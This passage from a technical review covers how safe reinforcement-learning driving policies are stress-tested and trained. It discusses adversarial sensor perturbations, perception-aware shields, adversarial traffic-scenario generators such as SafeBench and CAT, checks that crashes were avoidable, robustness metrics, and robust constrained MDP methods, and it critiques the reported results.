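When there were no errors, the Lagrangian policy had a perfect record, but it failed almost completely at the largest error bound. The new method limits both the estimated risk of collision and how much the policy's action may change when its observation changes.

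Its success rate is higher at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd, because the larger bound allows every error the smaller one does. If the policy was the same in both tests, the attacker at 0.05 missed errors the attacker at 0.03 had found, and the 87.2% overstates how well the policy handles the worst case. A failed attack doesn't prove a policy is safe. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks proven bounds instead.

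A tester also has to convert ε into physical units. If an input of 1 stands for 50 metres, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 2.5 metres.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changes the timing of the errors by limiting how much the error can change from one step to the next, which is closer to the lasting effect of fog. Policies trained under Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack coped with these linked errors on two car tasks but not on two tasks with a ball-shaped robot. Their cost rose from 8.6 under the original attack to 25.3 under the new one on the first ball task, and from 4.6 to 29.3 on the second. Xu and colleagues' own training method kept the cost to 3.8 and 1.6. However, their limit on the change grows with every step, so the errors become less closely linked as the run goes on.

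*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) limits how often the attacker can act, on the grounds that real disturbances are infrequent. This assumption fits a brief flash of glare better than fog that lasts the whole drive.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested the policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and got nearly the opposite ranking of defences. Their attack needs only 20 recordings of safe driving and practice in a similar environment, with no access to the policy's internal workings. At ε = 0.10, the car's cost in the Circle task was 97 without a defence and 65 after training under the maximum-cost attack. The drone's cost in the Run task was 66 without a defence and 108 after the same training. The best version of the penalty for reacting to small errors cut the cost to 0.8 for the car and zero for the drone, but it also halved the drone's reward without an attack, from 1,137 to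 553.

The larger bound may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues report training with ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, so the new test probably included larger errors than those policies were trained on. The new test also used only one trained policy per defence and task.

In a MetaDrive test from the same study, the attack barely changed reward (257 without it, 247 with it) but raised cost from 0.01 to 11.9. Cost in this test counts only the time steps in which the car exceeds 10 km/h, so the result shows that violations can rise while reward stays almost the same, but it does not show that the attack caused crashes.

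### Shields that allow for sensor errors

A shield can account for known error rates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield designed to act on the true state. Their system tracks the probability of each possible true state, given all sensor readings so far. It allows an action only if the original shield would probably allow it, even under the least favourable error rates that fit the test data.

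Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is on a crossing. The detector correctly reports an empty crossing as clear 95% of the time, and in fog tests it misses 20% to 40% of pedestrians. After one "clear" report, the probability that someone is there could still be as high as 4.5%. It falls to at most 1.9% after a second report and 0.8% after a third. If the shield requires 99% confidence that the crossing is empty, the car has to slow down until the third report. This calculation assumes that the pedestrian stays put and that the miss rate remains within the measured range at every step. If fog makes the detector miss the same person every time, the second and third reports add almost no information.

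Scarbro and Mangal measure error rates separately for each true state. A policy that drives through more crowded streets changes the detector's overall accuracy, but not its chance of missing a pedestrian at a given distance in given weather. Their method improved safety in four small test problems, including steering an aircraft along a taxiway, but none involved road traffic. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest problems.

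Li and colleagues make their filter stricter when the policy's networks are uncertain about the outcome of an action. This could help with unusual observations, but an observation that misses a pedestrian may look like an ordinary empty road, and then nothing in it would raise the networks' uncertainty.

### Separating perception failures from bad decisions

A tester can find out whether a missed detection or a bad decision caused a crash in fog by rerunning the same scenario and giving the driving policy different information.

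| Version | What the policy receives | What a crash suggests |
|---|---|---|
| True state | The correct position of every road user | The policy decides badly even with full information |
| Visible state | Correct positions, but only within the visible range | The policy does not allow for what it cannot see |
| Sensed state | The output of the perception system | If the other two versions are safe, a perception error contributed |

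The middle version matters because a crash that no longer happens when the policy is given the true state can still be the policy's fault. Suppose the detector picks up pedestrians only within 15 metres in dense fog, and the policy receives this range as an input. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 41 km/h or less. If it hits someone at 50 km/h, the policy is at fault because it drove too fast for a detector that was working as expected.

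The tester should compare the true-state and sensed-state versions scene by scene as well as in total. For example, a policy might crash in 4 of 100 scenes with the true state and in 19 with the sensed state. If 2 scenes end in a crash in both versions, 17 do so only with the sensed state and 2 only with the true state. In those last 2 scenes, a false detection may have slowed the car and prevented a crash with the sensed state. Other traffic also has to behave the same way at the start of each version, and repeating each version several times helps to rule out chance.

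The comparison is harder for a policy that takes camera images directly, because there is no list of road users to replace. The tester can instead render the same scene in clear weather and in fog, with the same tyre grip in both. A policy trained only on true positions may crash with sensed data simply because such data is new to it. Training it further on sensed data and repeating the test would show how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar inputs.

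## Unpredictable road users

A policy that receives the exact position of every road user can still crash, because positions do not show what people will do next. The driver ahead may stop for no visible reason, a cyclist may swerve around a parked van, and an oncoming car may run a red light. Such behaviour is rare in ordinary traffic, so testers have to script it, find it in recorded traffic or search for it in simulation.

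### Four sources of difficult behaviour

The simplest source is a hand-written event, such as the forced lane changes in Yan and colleagues' highway test or the cyclist who runs a red light in Lian and colleagues' junction. Hu and colleagues simulated a highway in CARLA with 15 to 25 other vehicles, where either the car ahead stopped suddenly or a car in the next lane cut in, chosen at random. Their policy succeeded more often than ten human drivers, but it had trained for 1,000 episodes in this scenario, while the drivers had only a standard training session on the simulator. Hand-written events are easy to repeat and explain, but they contain only the dangers somebody thought of. According to *PCASim* (2026), hand-made rules cannot cover every safety-critical case.

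A tester can also vary the driver model, the rule that moves each simulated vehicle. A common choice is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which calculates acceleration from a car's speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. At 14 m/s, a driver who prefers a gap of half a second follows at 7 metres, and one who prefers two seconds follows at 28 metres. Varying the preferred gap produces pushy and timid drivers, but not drivers who swerve or run red lights, because IDM only controls how a car follows the one ahead.

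Recordings of traffic contain real behaviour but few dangerous moments. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of about one safety-critical situation per 30,000 miles (48,000 km). At an average speed of 48 km/h, that is one in every 1,000 hours of driving, or one in 400,000 nine-second clips, on average. An advantage of recorded near misses is that the human driver avoided a crash, which shows that escape was possible.

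The fourth source is adversarial search, in which a program looks for behaviour that makes the policy fail.

### How adversarial search works

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian steps into its lane and stands still. The search repeats four steps:

1. Describe the pedestrian's behaviour with numbers, called parameters. Here there is only one, the distance d between the car and the pedestrian at the moment of the step.
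2. Simulate the drive with the policy in control of the car.
3. Score the danger, for example by the smallest gap between the two.
4. Change d in the direction that made the drive more dangerous, and simulate again.

If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 12.1 metres to stop. With d = 25 metres, it stops 12.9 metres short of the pedestrian. As the search reduces d to 18 metres and then 13, the gap shrinks to 5.9 metres and then 0.9. At 11 metres, the car hits the pedestrian.

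In practice, searches adjust many parameters at once, such as every point on another vehicle's path, so they need a better way to choose what to try next. Many treat the policy as a black box, using only the outcome of each drive, so they don't need access to the policy's network.

### SafeBench

SafeBench, which runs in CARLA, combines several of these methods in one test. Its eight scenario types come from a list of pre-crash situations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA): an obstacle on a straight road, an obstacle during a turn, a lane change, passing a vehicle, red-light running, an unprotected left turn, a right turn, and negotiation at a crossing. Each type has ten routes, which differ in features such as the number of lanes, road signs and surroundings.

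Four algorithms generated dangerous behaviour for every route. Some of them search for behaviour that endangers a stand-in driver, so Xu, Ding and colleagues trained a policy to act as that driver, using the RL algorithm SAC. The four algorithms produced 3,140 scenarios. The researchers ran each one with four RL drivers and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the drivers crashed.

| Generator | How it searches | Scenarios that crashed the stand-in | Scenarios kept |
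|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | Learns dangerous starting positions by trial and error | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvSim | Alters the paths of nearby vehicles, using earlier results to choose the next attempt | 62.0% | 73.1% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | Tries a grid of settings for hand-written rules | 67.0% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Adjusts many candidate paths together, within limits set by explicit knowledge | 73.4% | 82.1% |

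The last method was best at making the driving policy it searched against crash. Plain grid search transferred best to other driving policies, perhaps because it did not exploit the quirks of a single one.

The four drivers used the algorithms DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO. They had trained in random ordinary scenes with a penalty for collisions but no cost limit or shield. SafeBench scores them on ten measures: four of safety (collisions, red lights, stop signs and distance driven off the road), three of progress (keeping to the route, completing it and the time taken), and three of driving style (acceleration, turning rate and lane departures). A weighted sum gives an overall score, where higher is better.

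| Driver | Overall score, ordinary scenes | Overall score, safety-critical scenes | Collision rate, safety-critical | Route completion, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78.0% | 46.6% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 82.9% | 64.8% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60.3% | 75.1% |

Every driver did worse in the safety-critical scenes, but the way the scenes were selected guarantees much of this. If at least two of the four drivers crash in every scenario, their average collision rate must be at least 50%, provided that the final test reproduces the earlier drives. The actual average was 75%. This rate applies only to a selected set of hard cases, so it can't be used to estimate crash rates on real roads.

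In these results, each driver also received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate and a signal for a vehicle in front. None of these reveals a car approaching from the side, so missing information, rather than bad decisions, probably caused some of the crashes. Xu, Ding and colleagues also tested drivers with richer inputs, including camera images.

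They conclude that there is a trade-off between performance in ordinary and safety-critical scenes, because SAC had the best ordinary score and the worst safety-critical one, while PPO had the best safety-critical score but a lower ordinary score than SAC and TD3. However, the ordinary scores of SAC, TD3 and PPO are within 0.014 of one another, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary across training runs. DDPG did badly in both kinds of scene. Across all four drivers, the two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.35, whereas a trade-off would produce a negative one, but four points are too few to establish either. SAC may also have done badly in the safety-critical scenes because some of the attacks came from a search against another SAC policy.

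A second claimed trade-off, between safety and progress, has a similar problem, because a driver that gets further also meets more red lights. PPO completed the largest share of its route and ran the most red lights, while DDPG ran the fewest and completed less than half of its route.

### What later methods add

Two studies from 2026 extend parts of this design. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* reports that most methods take the starting scene from recorded driving and change only what happens next. It instead trains a generator to place vehicles so that danger develops from their starting positions. In *CrashDiffuser*, the tester chooses head, rear or side contact, and the attacking vehicle replans its path during the drive.

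*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a closed-loop test in the nuPlan simulator. The tester picks one vehicle as the attacker, which is controlled by a diffusion model that turns random noise into a realistic path. Background vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements, so they cannot react to the car under test.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made template for each scenario type with a description in ordinary language. A large language model turns the description into a formal specification, a program checks the specification for errors, and a solver changes an existing scene as little as possible to satisfy it. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 NHTSA pre-crash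 types that the public data can represent.

These studies use different platforms, driving systems and measures, so their results are harder to compare than those of the four SafeBench drivers.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that rewards only danger will go past the most useful scenario. In the pedestrian example, any car that needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² will crash if the pedestrian is 11 metres away. If the search scores impact speed, it moves on to 5 metres, where the car hits the pedestrian at full speed before it starts to brake, so a careful policy and a careless one get the same result.

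The useful test distances are between 12.1 metres, which the faster policy needs to stop, and 17.1 metres, which a slower policy with a one-second reaction time needs. In this range the slower policy crashes and the faster one does not, so a collision points to a fault that training could correct. SafeBench's selection rule does not favour this range. It also keeps scenarios in which no driver could avoid a crash, because all four policies crash in them.

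Unavoidable crashes can still provide some information if the tester records impact speed as well as whether a collision occurred. With the pedestrian 11 metres away, the policy that reacts in half a second hits them at 4 m/s, while one that never brakes hits them at 10 m/s. These cases test how well a policy reduces harm, and including them in a collision rate hides the difference in impact speed.

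Researchers who use adversarial search answer the objection by limiting the attacker to plausible behaviour and checking that the tested car could have avoided the collision.

### Limits on plausibility

Zeng and colleagues set physical limits on every vehicle they change, restricting its acceleration, turning rate, sideways acceleration, speed and path curvature. In *GENESIS-RL*, by Yang, Beck and colleagues (2024), an attacker controls the weather but can change each setting by at most 5% of its range per step, so fog needs at least 20 steps to go from none to its densest. Whether this looks natural depends on the length of a step, since at 20 steps a second the fog could reach full density in one second. The researchers suggest that the same framework could also control how aggressively other vehicles drive.

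Other limits come from recorded behaviour. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adopts an approach from an earlier method, CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), in which a model trained to predict traffic proposes 32 possible paths for one vehicle. The program then picks the path with the highest product of three probabilities: that a driver would take the path, that the car under test would respond in a given way, and that the two would collide. If the response is equally likely for two paths, only the other two probabilities affect the choice. A path with a probability of 0.20 and a collision probability of 0.30 scores 0.06, while a path with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.95 scores about 0.01. The program picks the first path, although the second is more likely to end in a collision if a driver takes it.

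Mei and colleagues point out that a road user can behave plausibly and still leave the car being tested no way to avoid a collision. For example, drivers sometimes pull out directly in front of another car. A tester therefore needs to check separately whether the tested car could have avoided the collision.

### Checks for an escape

Zeng and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier approaches to generating attacks and responses. Three of the seven have no test for accepting a scenario, and only two base acceptance on having found an escape or remedy.

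Their own definition starts when the attack becomes observable. If the car ahead brakes, this happens when its deceleration exceeds 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. The car under test must then continue as before for another 0.6 seconds, to allow for reaction time. The scenario is avoidable if the car can then follow a path that obeys its physical limits, stays on the road and avoids all collisions except being hit from behind by another vehicle.

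If a program adjusts the attacker and the response together, it can satisfy the safety requirement by moving the attacker out of the way, which cancels the attack. Zeng and colleagues therefore first fix the attack against a car that does not react, then search for the response. In a separate check that did not rely on the specification, the share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher with their method than with a conventional method tuned for each scenario type.

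Mei and colleagues call a scenario φ′ solvable if

max J(π, φ′) ≥ δ

where the maximum is over all possible policies π, J is the expected reward, and δ is a minimum safety threshold. Nobody can try every policy, so they use one rule-based expert driver instead. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then trained the generator to prefer attacks that the expert survived. The share of solvable scenarios rose from 96.05% to 99.87%, while the average minimum time to collision hardly changed (0.582 against 0.577 seconds), so the attacks came just as close.

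Two other studies use different checks. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a search for escape maneuvers that range from braking to accelerating and from steering left to steering right. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) applies a simple calculation to the last two seconds before the collision and calls the result weak evidence of a correctable fault.

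| Study | What counts as avoidable | Reaction delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | A path without contact that stays on the road | 0.6 s in the braking scenario | Valid scenarios for 11 of 16 types |
| *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* | A path that clears the attacker by 4 m | 1 s | 15% of attacks rejected |
| Mei and colleagues | The expert completes 85% of the route without a collision | None stated | Unsolvable share cut from 3.95% to 0.13% |
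| *Teach-to-Crash* | At any sampled instant, 5 m of free space to the side or enough road ahead to stop | None | A rough indicator only |

The same event can be avoidable under one of these definitions and unavoidable under another. Suppose a car at 8 m/s cuts in ahead of one at 14 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 7 m/s² but cannot swerve. The rear car needs a gap of 6.2 metres to avoid a collision if its delay is 0.6 seconds, and 8.6 metres if its delay is 1 second. A cut-in at 7 metres is therefore avoidable only under the definition with the shorter delay.

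The expert that Mei and colleagues use receives the true future movements of all vehicles, so it can brake before another car begins to turn. This makes some scenarios look solvable when no real driver could foresee the danger. The expert also keeps to its lane, so it may fail where a better driver would swerve to safety. Zeng and colleagues also give their solver the attacker's future path, so they repeat the check with a fixed braking response that does not use it.

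*Teach-to-Crash* uses an even more lenient calculation. If a car cuts in one second before impact, the crash counts as avoidable because the driver could have stopped a second earlier, when the road was clear and there was no reason to brake.

Checking whether a collision was avoidable can also hide a policy's mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to stop. If the tester takes the car's speed at that moment as given, the collision counts as unavoidable, even though a policy that had slowed down beside the van would have avoided it. For hidden pedestrians and other foreseeable dangers, the tester should start the check from an earlier moment, when the car can still choose its speed.

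### Training against an adversary

A developer can use the same search to improve a policy. In closed-loop adversarial training, the program picks a recorded scene, generates an attack on the current policy, lets the policy drive and updates it with the result. The next attack then targets the updated policy. Mei and colleagues write the basic version as

max over θ, min over ψ of E[ J(π_θ, φ′) ]

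where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, ψ for those in the generator's, and φ′ for the attacked scene. The generator tries to lower the reward and the policy tries to raise it. According to *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), this differs from training on replayed scenes mainly in how the program chooses its training scenarios.

Unavoidable attacks are especially harmful in training. If every action ends in a crash, the reward gives the policy no information about which action was better, and the policy may learn only to drive too cautiously. If training includes a cost limit, unavoidable crashes can also make it impossible to drive without exceeding that limit, which pushes the policy towards staying parked.

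Mei and colleagues tested whether solvable attacks help. They trained policies with TD3, without a cost limit, on 382 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and tested them on 98 others. Their full method also predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene and more often picks scenes where it is likely to fail. A scene with a predicted success rate of 20% receives four times the weight of one with 80%. The ± values give the spread in percentage points.

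| Training scenes | Ordinary test: crashed | Ordinary test: route completion | Adversarial test: crashed | Adversarial test: route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 73.7% | 40.3% ± 1.5 | 65.8% |
| CAT attacks | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 75.7% | 35.8% ± 2.0 | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 77.8% | 33.3% ± 1.3 | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, likely failures first | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 79.3% | 31.4% ± 3.5 | 71.7% |

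Adversarial training reduced crashes both in ordinary traffic and under attack. The cars also covered more of their routes, so they did not become safer by standing still. The separate effect of solvability is less certain, because the crash rate in ordinary traffic was only 1.2 percentage points lower than with CAT, which is less than the spread. A large effect would be surprising, since about 96% of the original attacks were already solvable by the expert's standard. Choosing likely failures lowered the crash rate by a further 3 points.

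The full method took 564,274 training steps to reach a crash rate of 16%, 40.6% fewer steps than CAT. That count excludes the simulated drives Mei and colleagues used beforehand to train the success predictor. The best policy still crashed in about one in eight ordinary scenes.

Zeng and colleagues also trained driving systems on their generated scenarios, which reduced failures in critical situations. How much failures fell depended on the following distance required in the example responses, not on which generator produced the scenarios. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the car to keep its distance, which a developer could also do without an adversary.

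### Different generators for training and testing

A policy trained against one generator can learn patterns specific to that generator. Suppose the generator's attacking cars always drift towards the lane marking for a second before they cut in. The policy learns to brake when it detects the drift, and it passes every test from the same generator. If a second generator produces cars that cut in without drifting, the policy may crash as often as it did before it learned to brake for the drift.

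Mei and colleagues do not state which generator produced their adversarial test scenes. If that generator was also used in training, part of the improvement in those scenes could come from familiarity. Testing one method's policy on the other's attacks would not fully rule this out, because the solvable generator is a fine-tuned traffic-prediction model, and the original model supplies similar paths. The ordinary test is stronger evidence because its scenes come from recordings the policies had not trained on.

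Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, used an independent closed-loop test. They turned recorded scenes into realistic-looking dangerous ones, paired each with an example of how to avoid the collision, and trained two driving systems on them. One of them, UniAD, became much better at predicting the right path in open-loop tests but improved only modestly in the closed-loop test, where it had to drive. A developer who ran only the open-loop tests would have overestimated the gain in safety.

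To avoid these errors, a tester can set aside recorded scenes, hand-written events and attacks from an unrelated generator before training starts. The tester can then check that each attack leaves the policy a way to avoid a crash, and report the results for the three sources separately. Unlike SafeBench, the tester should not choose attacks by whether they crash the policies being compared. A fixed set lets every policy face the same events, while a fresh search against each finished policy can find weaknesses that the fixed set misses.

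## Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well a fixed policy maintains its performance and stays within its cost limit when conditions change. The usual constraint in safe RL measures robustness poorly because it limits the average cost over all drives. Suppose 90% of a policy's drives are on dry roads, with an expected cost of 0.02, and 10% are on snow, with an expected cost of 0.82. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, so the policy meets a limit of 0.10. But if the cost is the number of collisions and a collision ends the drive, the policy crashes in about four out of five drives on snow.

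The average cost also depends on the weather. In a town where 20% of drives take place on snow, the same policy has an average cost of 0.18 and exceeds the limit, although it drives exactly as before. Lagrangian training does little to prevent this. It applies the same penalty to a collision in any condition, so the policy first learns to avoid the collisions it can prevent with the least loss of reward. Avoiding collisions on snow would require the car to slow down a great deal, so the policy may learn to avoid those last.

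### Conditions and worst cases

A tester can detect the problem with four measures. In the table, K is the number of conditions, N is the number of drives, and c₍₁₎, c₍₂₎ and so on are the costs of the drives from highest to lowest. The last column assumes 1,000 drives, with 18 collisions in 900 dry drives and 82 in 100 snowy ones.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in condition k | Cₖ = total cost in condition k / number of drives in it | 0.02 dry, 0.82 snow |
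| Worst-condition cost | Highest Cₖ | 0.82 |
| Share of conditions within the limit | Number of conditions with Cₖ ≤ d / K | 50% |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | (c₍₁₎ + … + c₍ₘ₎) / m, where m = αN | 1.00 for α = 10% |

The share of conditions within the limit depends on how the tester divides them. If there are two conditions and only dry driving meets the limit, the share is 50%. If the tester then splits the dry drives into nine groups by time of day, and each group meets the limit, the share rises to 90%.

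The worst-condition cost can't be diluted like this, but it is sensitive to chance. With 20 conditions, 50 drives in each and a true collision rate of 2% everywhere, there is about an 80% chance that at least one condition will have a measured rate of 6% or more. A tester should repeat the worst condition with new drives before drawing conclusions from it.

CVaR is the average cost of the worst drives, here the worst 10%. It adds little when every collision counts as 1. A policy that crashes in 10% of drives on every surface also has a CVaR of 1.00, so CVaR doesn't distinguish it from the policy that fails on snow. CVaR is more useful when the cost reflects severity. Suppose one policy has 100 collisions in 1,000 drives, all at 2 m/s, and another has 90 at 1 m/s and 10 at 11 m/s. If impact speed is the cost, both policies average 0.2 m/s per drive, but the worst 1% of drives average 2 m/s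 for the first policy and 11 m/s for the second.

### Paired tests

A higher cost on snowy routes may have a cause other than snow, such as busier junctions. In a paired test, the policy drives each route twice, and the tester changes only one thing between drives.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 such pairs in CARLA. The routes average 219 metres and lie in a large map with residential, industrial and rural areas. One drive in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road. The other has the same location and traffic but adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a parked car at an odd angle. For a measure M, the relative change is

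100 × (M_gen − M_ID) / M_ID

where M_ID is the result on the familiar routes and M_gen the result on the changed ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned drivers three times each, along with a rule-based expert that they had extended to handle the new scenarios.

| Driver | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
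| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The paper does not describe any of the seven as trained by RL. Its introduction cites two RL systems among the recent drivers whose claimed robustness needs checking, but neither is among the seven. The results are therefore evidence about learned drivers in general, and a constrained RL policy might do better or worse.

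Average success fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%, and the average relative drop was 22.8%. Readers need both the relative change and the original values, because a driver that already fails often has few successes left to lose. Orion had the smallest relative drop but still succeeded less often on the changed routes than PlanT 2.0, which had the largest. A low starting value can also make the percentage meaningless. For example, UniAD's combined score rose by 84% when drivers had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but this was an increase from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

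Relative change works even less well for costs, because it doesn't show whether a policy exceeds the limit. If one policy's cost doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 and another's rises by half, from 0.04 to 0.06, only the second exceeds a limit of 0.05. A tester can instead report each policy's two costs alongside the limit.

### What the pairs revealed

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four best drivers by type of change, using a score that combines success with CARLA's usual driving score.

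| Type of change | Example | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour needed | Waiting at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | Construction site without its cones | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down | Animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
| Irrelevant object | Construction site beside the road | −4.4% |

Several driving models had evidently learned to react to particular CARLA objects rather than to the blocked lane. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, yet its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign and left the cones. When a mailbox stood on the centre line, where it blocked nothing, PlanT 2.0 swerved as if it had reached a construction site.

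In the sensor tests described earlier, a tester who gave PlanT 2.0 true positions and saw it crash would correctly conclude that its decision was at fault, but only the paired routes showed that the decision depended on cones.

The largest drop in the table reflects both the difficulty of the new task and its unfamiliarity. In the class with pedestrians walking in the lane, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. For this class, as for a blocked road or a wall across the road, the familiar half of the pair is the same road with nothing on it, which is a much easier task. To measure unfamiliarity alone, a tester would need a baseline with an equally slow road user the driver already knows, such as a cyclist. The expert's 95.3% confirms that a driver with full information can solve nearly all of the changed routes.

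With 100 pairs and 17 classes, each class has about six pairs on average. If a single route changes from success to failure in all three repetitions, the result for its class changes by about 17 percentage points, so results for the broad types are better evidence than results for individual classes.

### Constraints under the worst dynamics

Measuring each condition separately reveals a failure on snow but does nothing to correct it. A designer who knows the conditions in advance can give each one its own cost limit and its own multiplier. The robust CMDP goes further and covers every set of dynamics within a range. The dynamics P are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, and the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains all the dynamics the policy should be prepared for, such as those of roads with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8. The problem is to find the policy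 π that

maximises min J(π, P)  subject to  max C(π, P) ≤ d

where the minimum and the maximum each range over all P in 𝒫. The policy that opens this section would fail, because its cost on snow counts in full however rare snow is.

Lagrangian methods are less reliable here. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example that has two states. The first state earns the main reward, and the second earns a separate reward that must reach a required total. An action that tries to move from the first state to the second succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%.

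With a required total of 0.1, the formulas in the proof give a best policy that tries to move 42% of the time and earns a worst-case main reward of 1.73. No weight on the second reward leads a Lagrangian method to this policy. At any weight below about 2.45, the method selects a policy that never tries to move and misses the requirement. At any higher weight, it selects one that always tries, which earns only 1.45. Adjusting the weight can therefore make training alternate between a policy that breaks the constraint and one that gives up more main reward than necessary.

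The duality gap is the difference between the best value a Lagrangian calculation predicts and the best value any policy can reach. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required total of 1, and no policy in their example can guarantee more than 0.22. For a required total of 0.1, which is reachable, the gap is about 0.03. Their conclusion that a gap can exist still holds. They add that a Lagrangian method may still find the best policy when there is a gap.

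Their own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), avoids the price. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of every constraint, then does one of three things:

- If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a set tolerance, RRPO updates it only to reduce that violation.
- If the constraints hold but the reward has fallen clearly below the current target, RRPO updates the policy to raise the reward.
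- If both are acceptable, RRPO stores the policy and makes its reward the new target.

Ma and colleagues prove that, after T updates, the shortfall in reward and the remaining violation are each at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with 1/√T and one proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. The proof assumes accurate estimates of the worst case and enough exploration of every state. The first version of the paper left out the second term, which they added after the error was found in a public review.

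Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the Lagrangian and train an opponent alongside the policy. Each small policy update balances improvement against distance from the previous policy. The opponent then changes the dynamics within the uncertainty set to make the combined score of reward and weighted constraint costs as bad as possible, and the method adjusts the weights, which are the Lagrange multipliers. When values are estimated from samples, the proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about eight times as many. The bound on constraint costs applies to the average over all the policies produced during training, so the last policy may be worse.

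These papers don't test either method on driving. RRPO was tested on a small grid with obstacles, a car that must climb a hill and a simulated running robot. On the grid, a policy trained without robustness took a short path past the obstacles, which becomes unsafe when moves can slip, while RRPO took a longer, safer path. When the researchers raised gravity by 20% in the hill task, RRPO broke the speed limit much less than the ordinary method. Bossens and Nitanda's tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and managing an inventory.

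### Too much caution

A wider uncertainty set protects against more conditions but makes the policy drive more slowly in all of them, unless it can detect which one it is in. Suppose a car must be able to stop within 25 metres and reacts in half a second. If the set contains only dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), the car can travel at 59 km/h. Adding snow (μ = 0.2) lowers the maximum to 32 km/h, and adding ice (μ = 0.1) lowers it to 24 km/h. A policy that can't detect the grip must then drive at 24 km/h even on dry asphalt, so a kilometre takes about two and a half minutes instead of one. If the set is widened further, the car may be able to meet the stopping requirement only by staying parked.

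The uncertainty sets in these two papers can also contain dynamics that no real road has. Both let the worst case vary independently from state to state, and RRPO's set also lets it vary from action to action. For example, the road could be icy whenever the car brakes and dry whenever it accelerates. A policy trained to handle this drives more cautiously than a uniformly icy road requires.

The guarantees also weaken as the set of possible dynamics widens. Ma and colleagues measure this width as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same outcome under two dynamics in the set. In a deterministic simulator, the same braking command always produces one speed at μ = 0.2 and another at μ = 0.8, so the width is 1, the maximum. More training can't reduce the error that comes from this width. Bossens and Nitanda's sample-based proof requires a width proportional to (1 − γ)⁴. At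 γ = 0.99, that is 10⁻⁸ times a constant the paper doesn't specify, which is far narrower than the difference between wet and dry roads.

The pole-balancing results measure how much return a policy loses by being cautious. A policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the pole stays up, and it has to keep the cart's average speed below a limit. The researchers tested each policy under 176 variations of the dynamics. The penalised return in the table is the return minus a fixed multiple of any excess over the limit.

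| Mirror-descent training | Steps | Average return | Average penalised return | Lowest penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With constraint | 20,000 | 37.3 | 35.5 | 8.6 |
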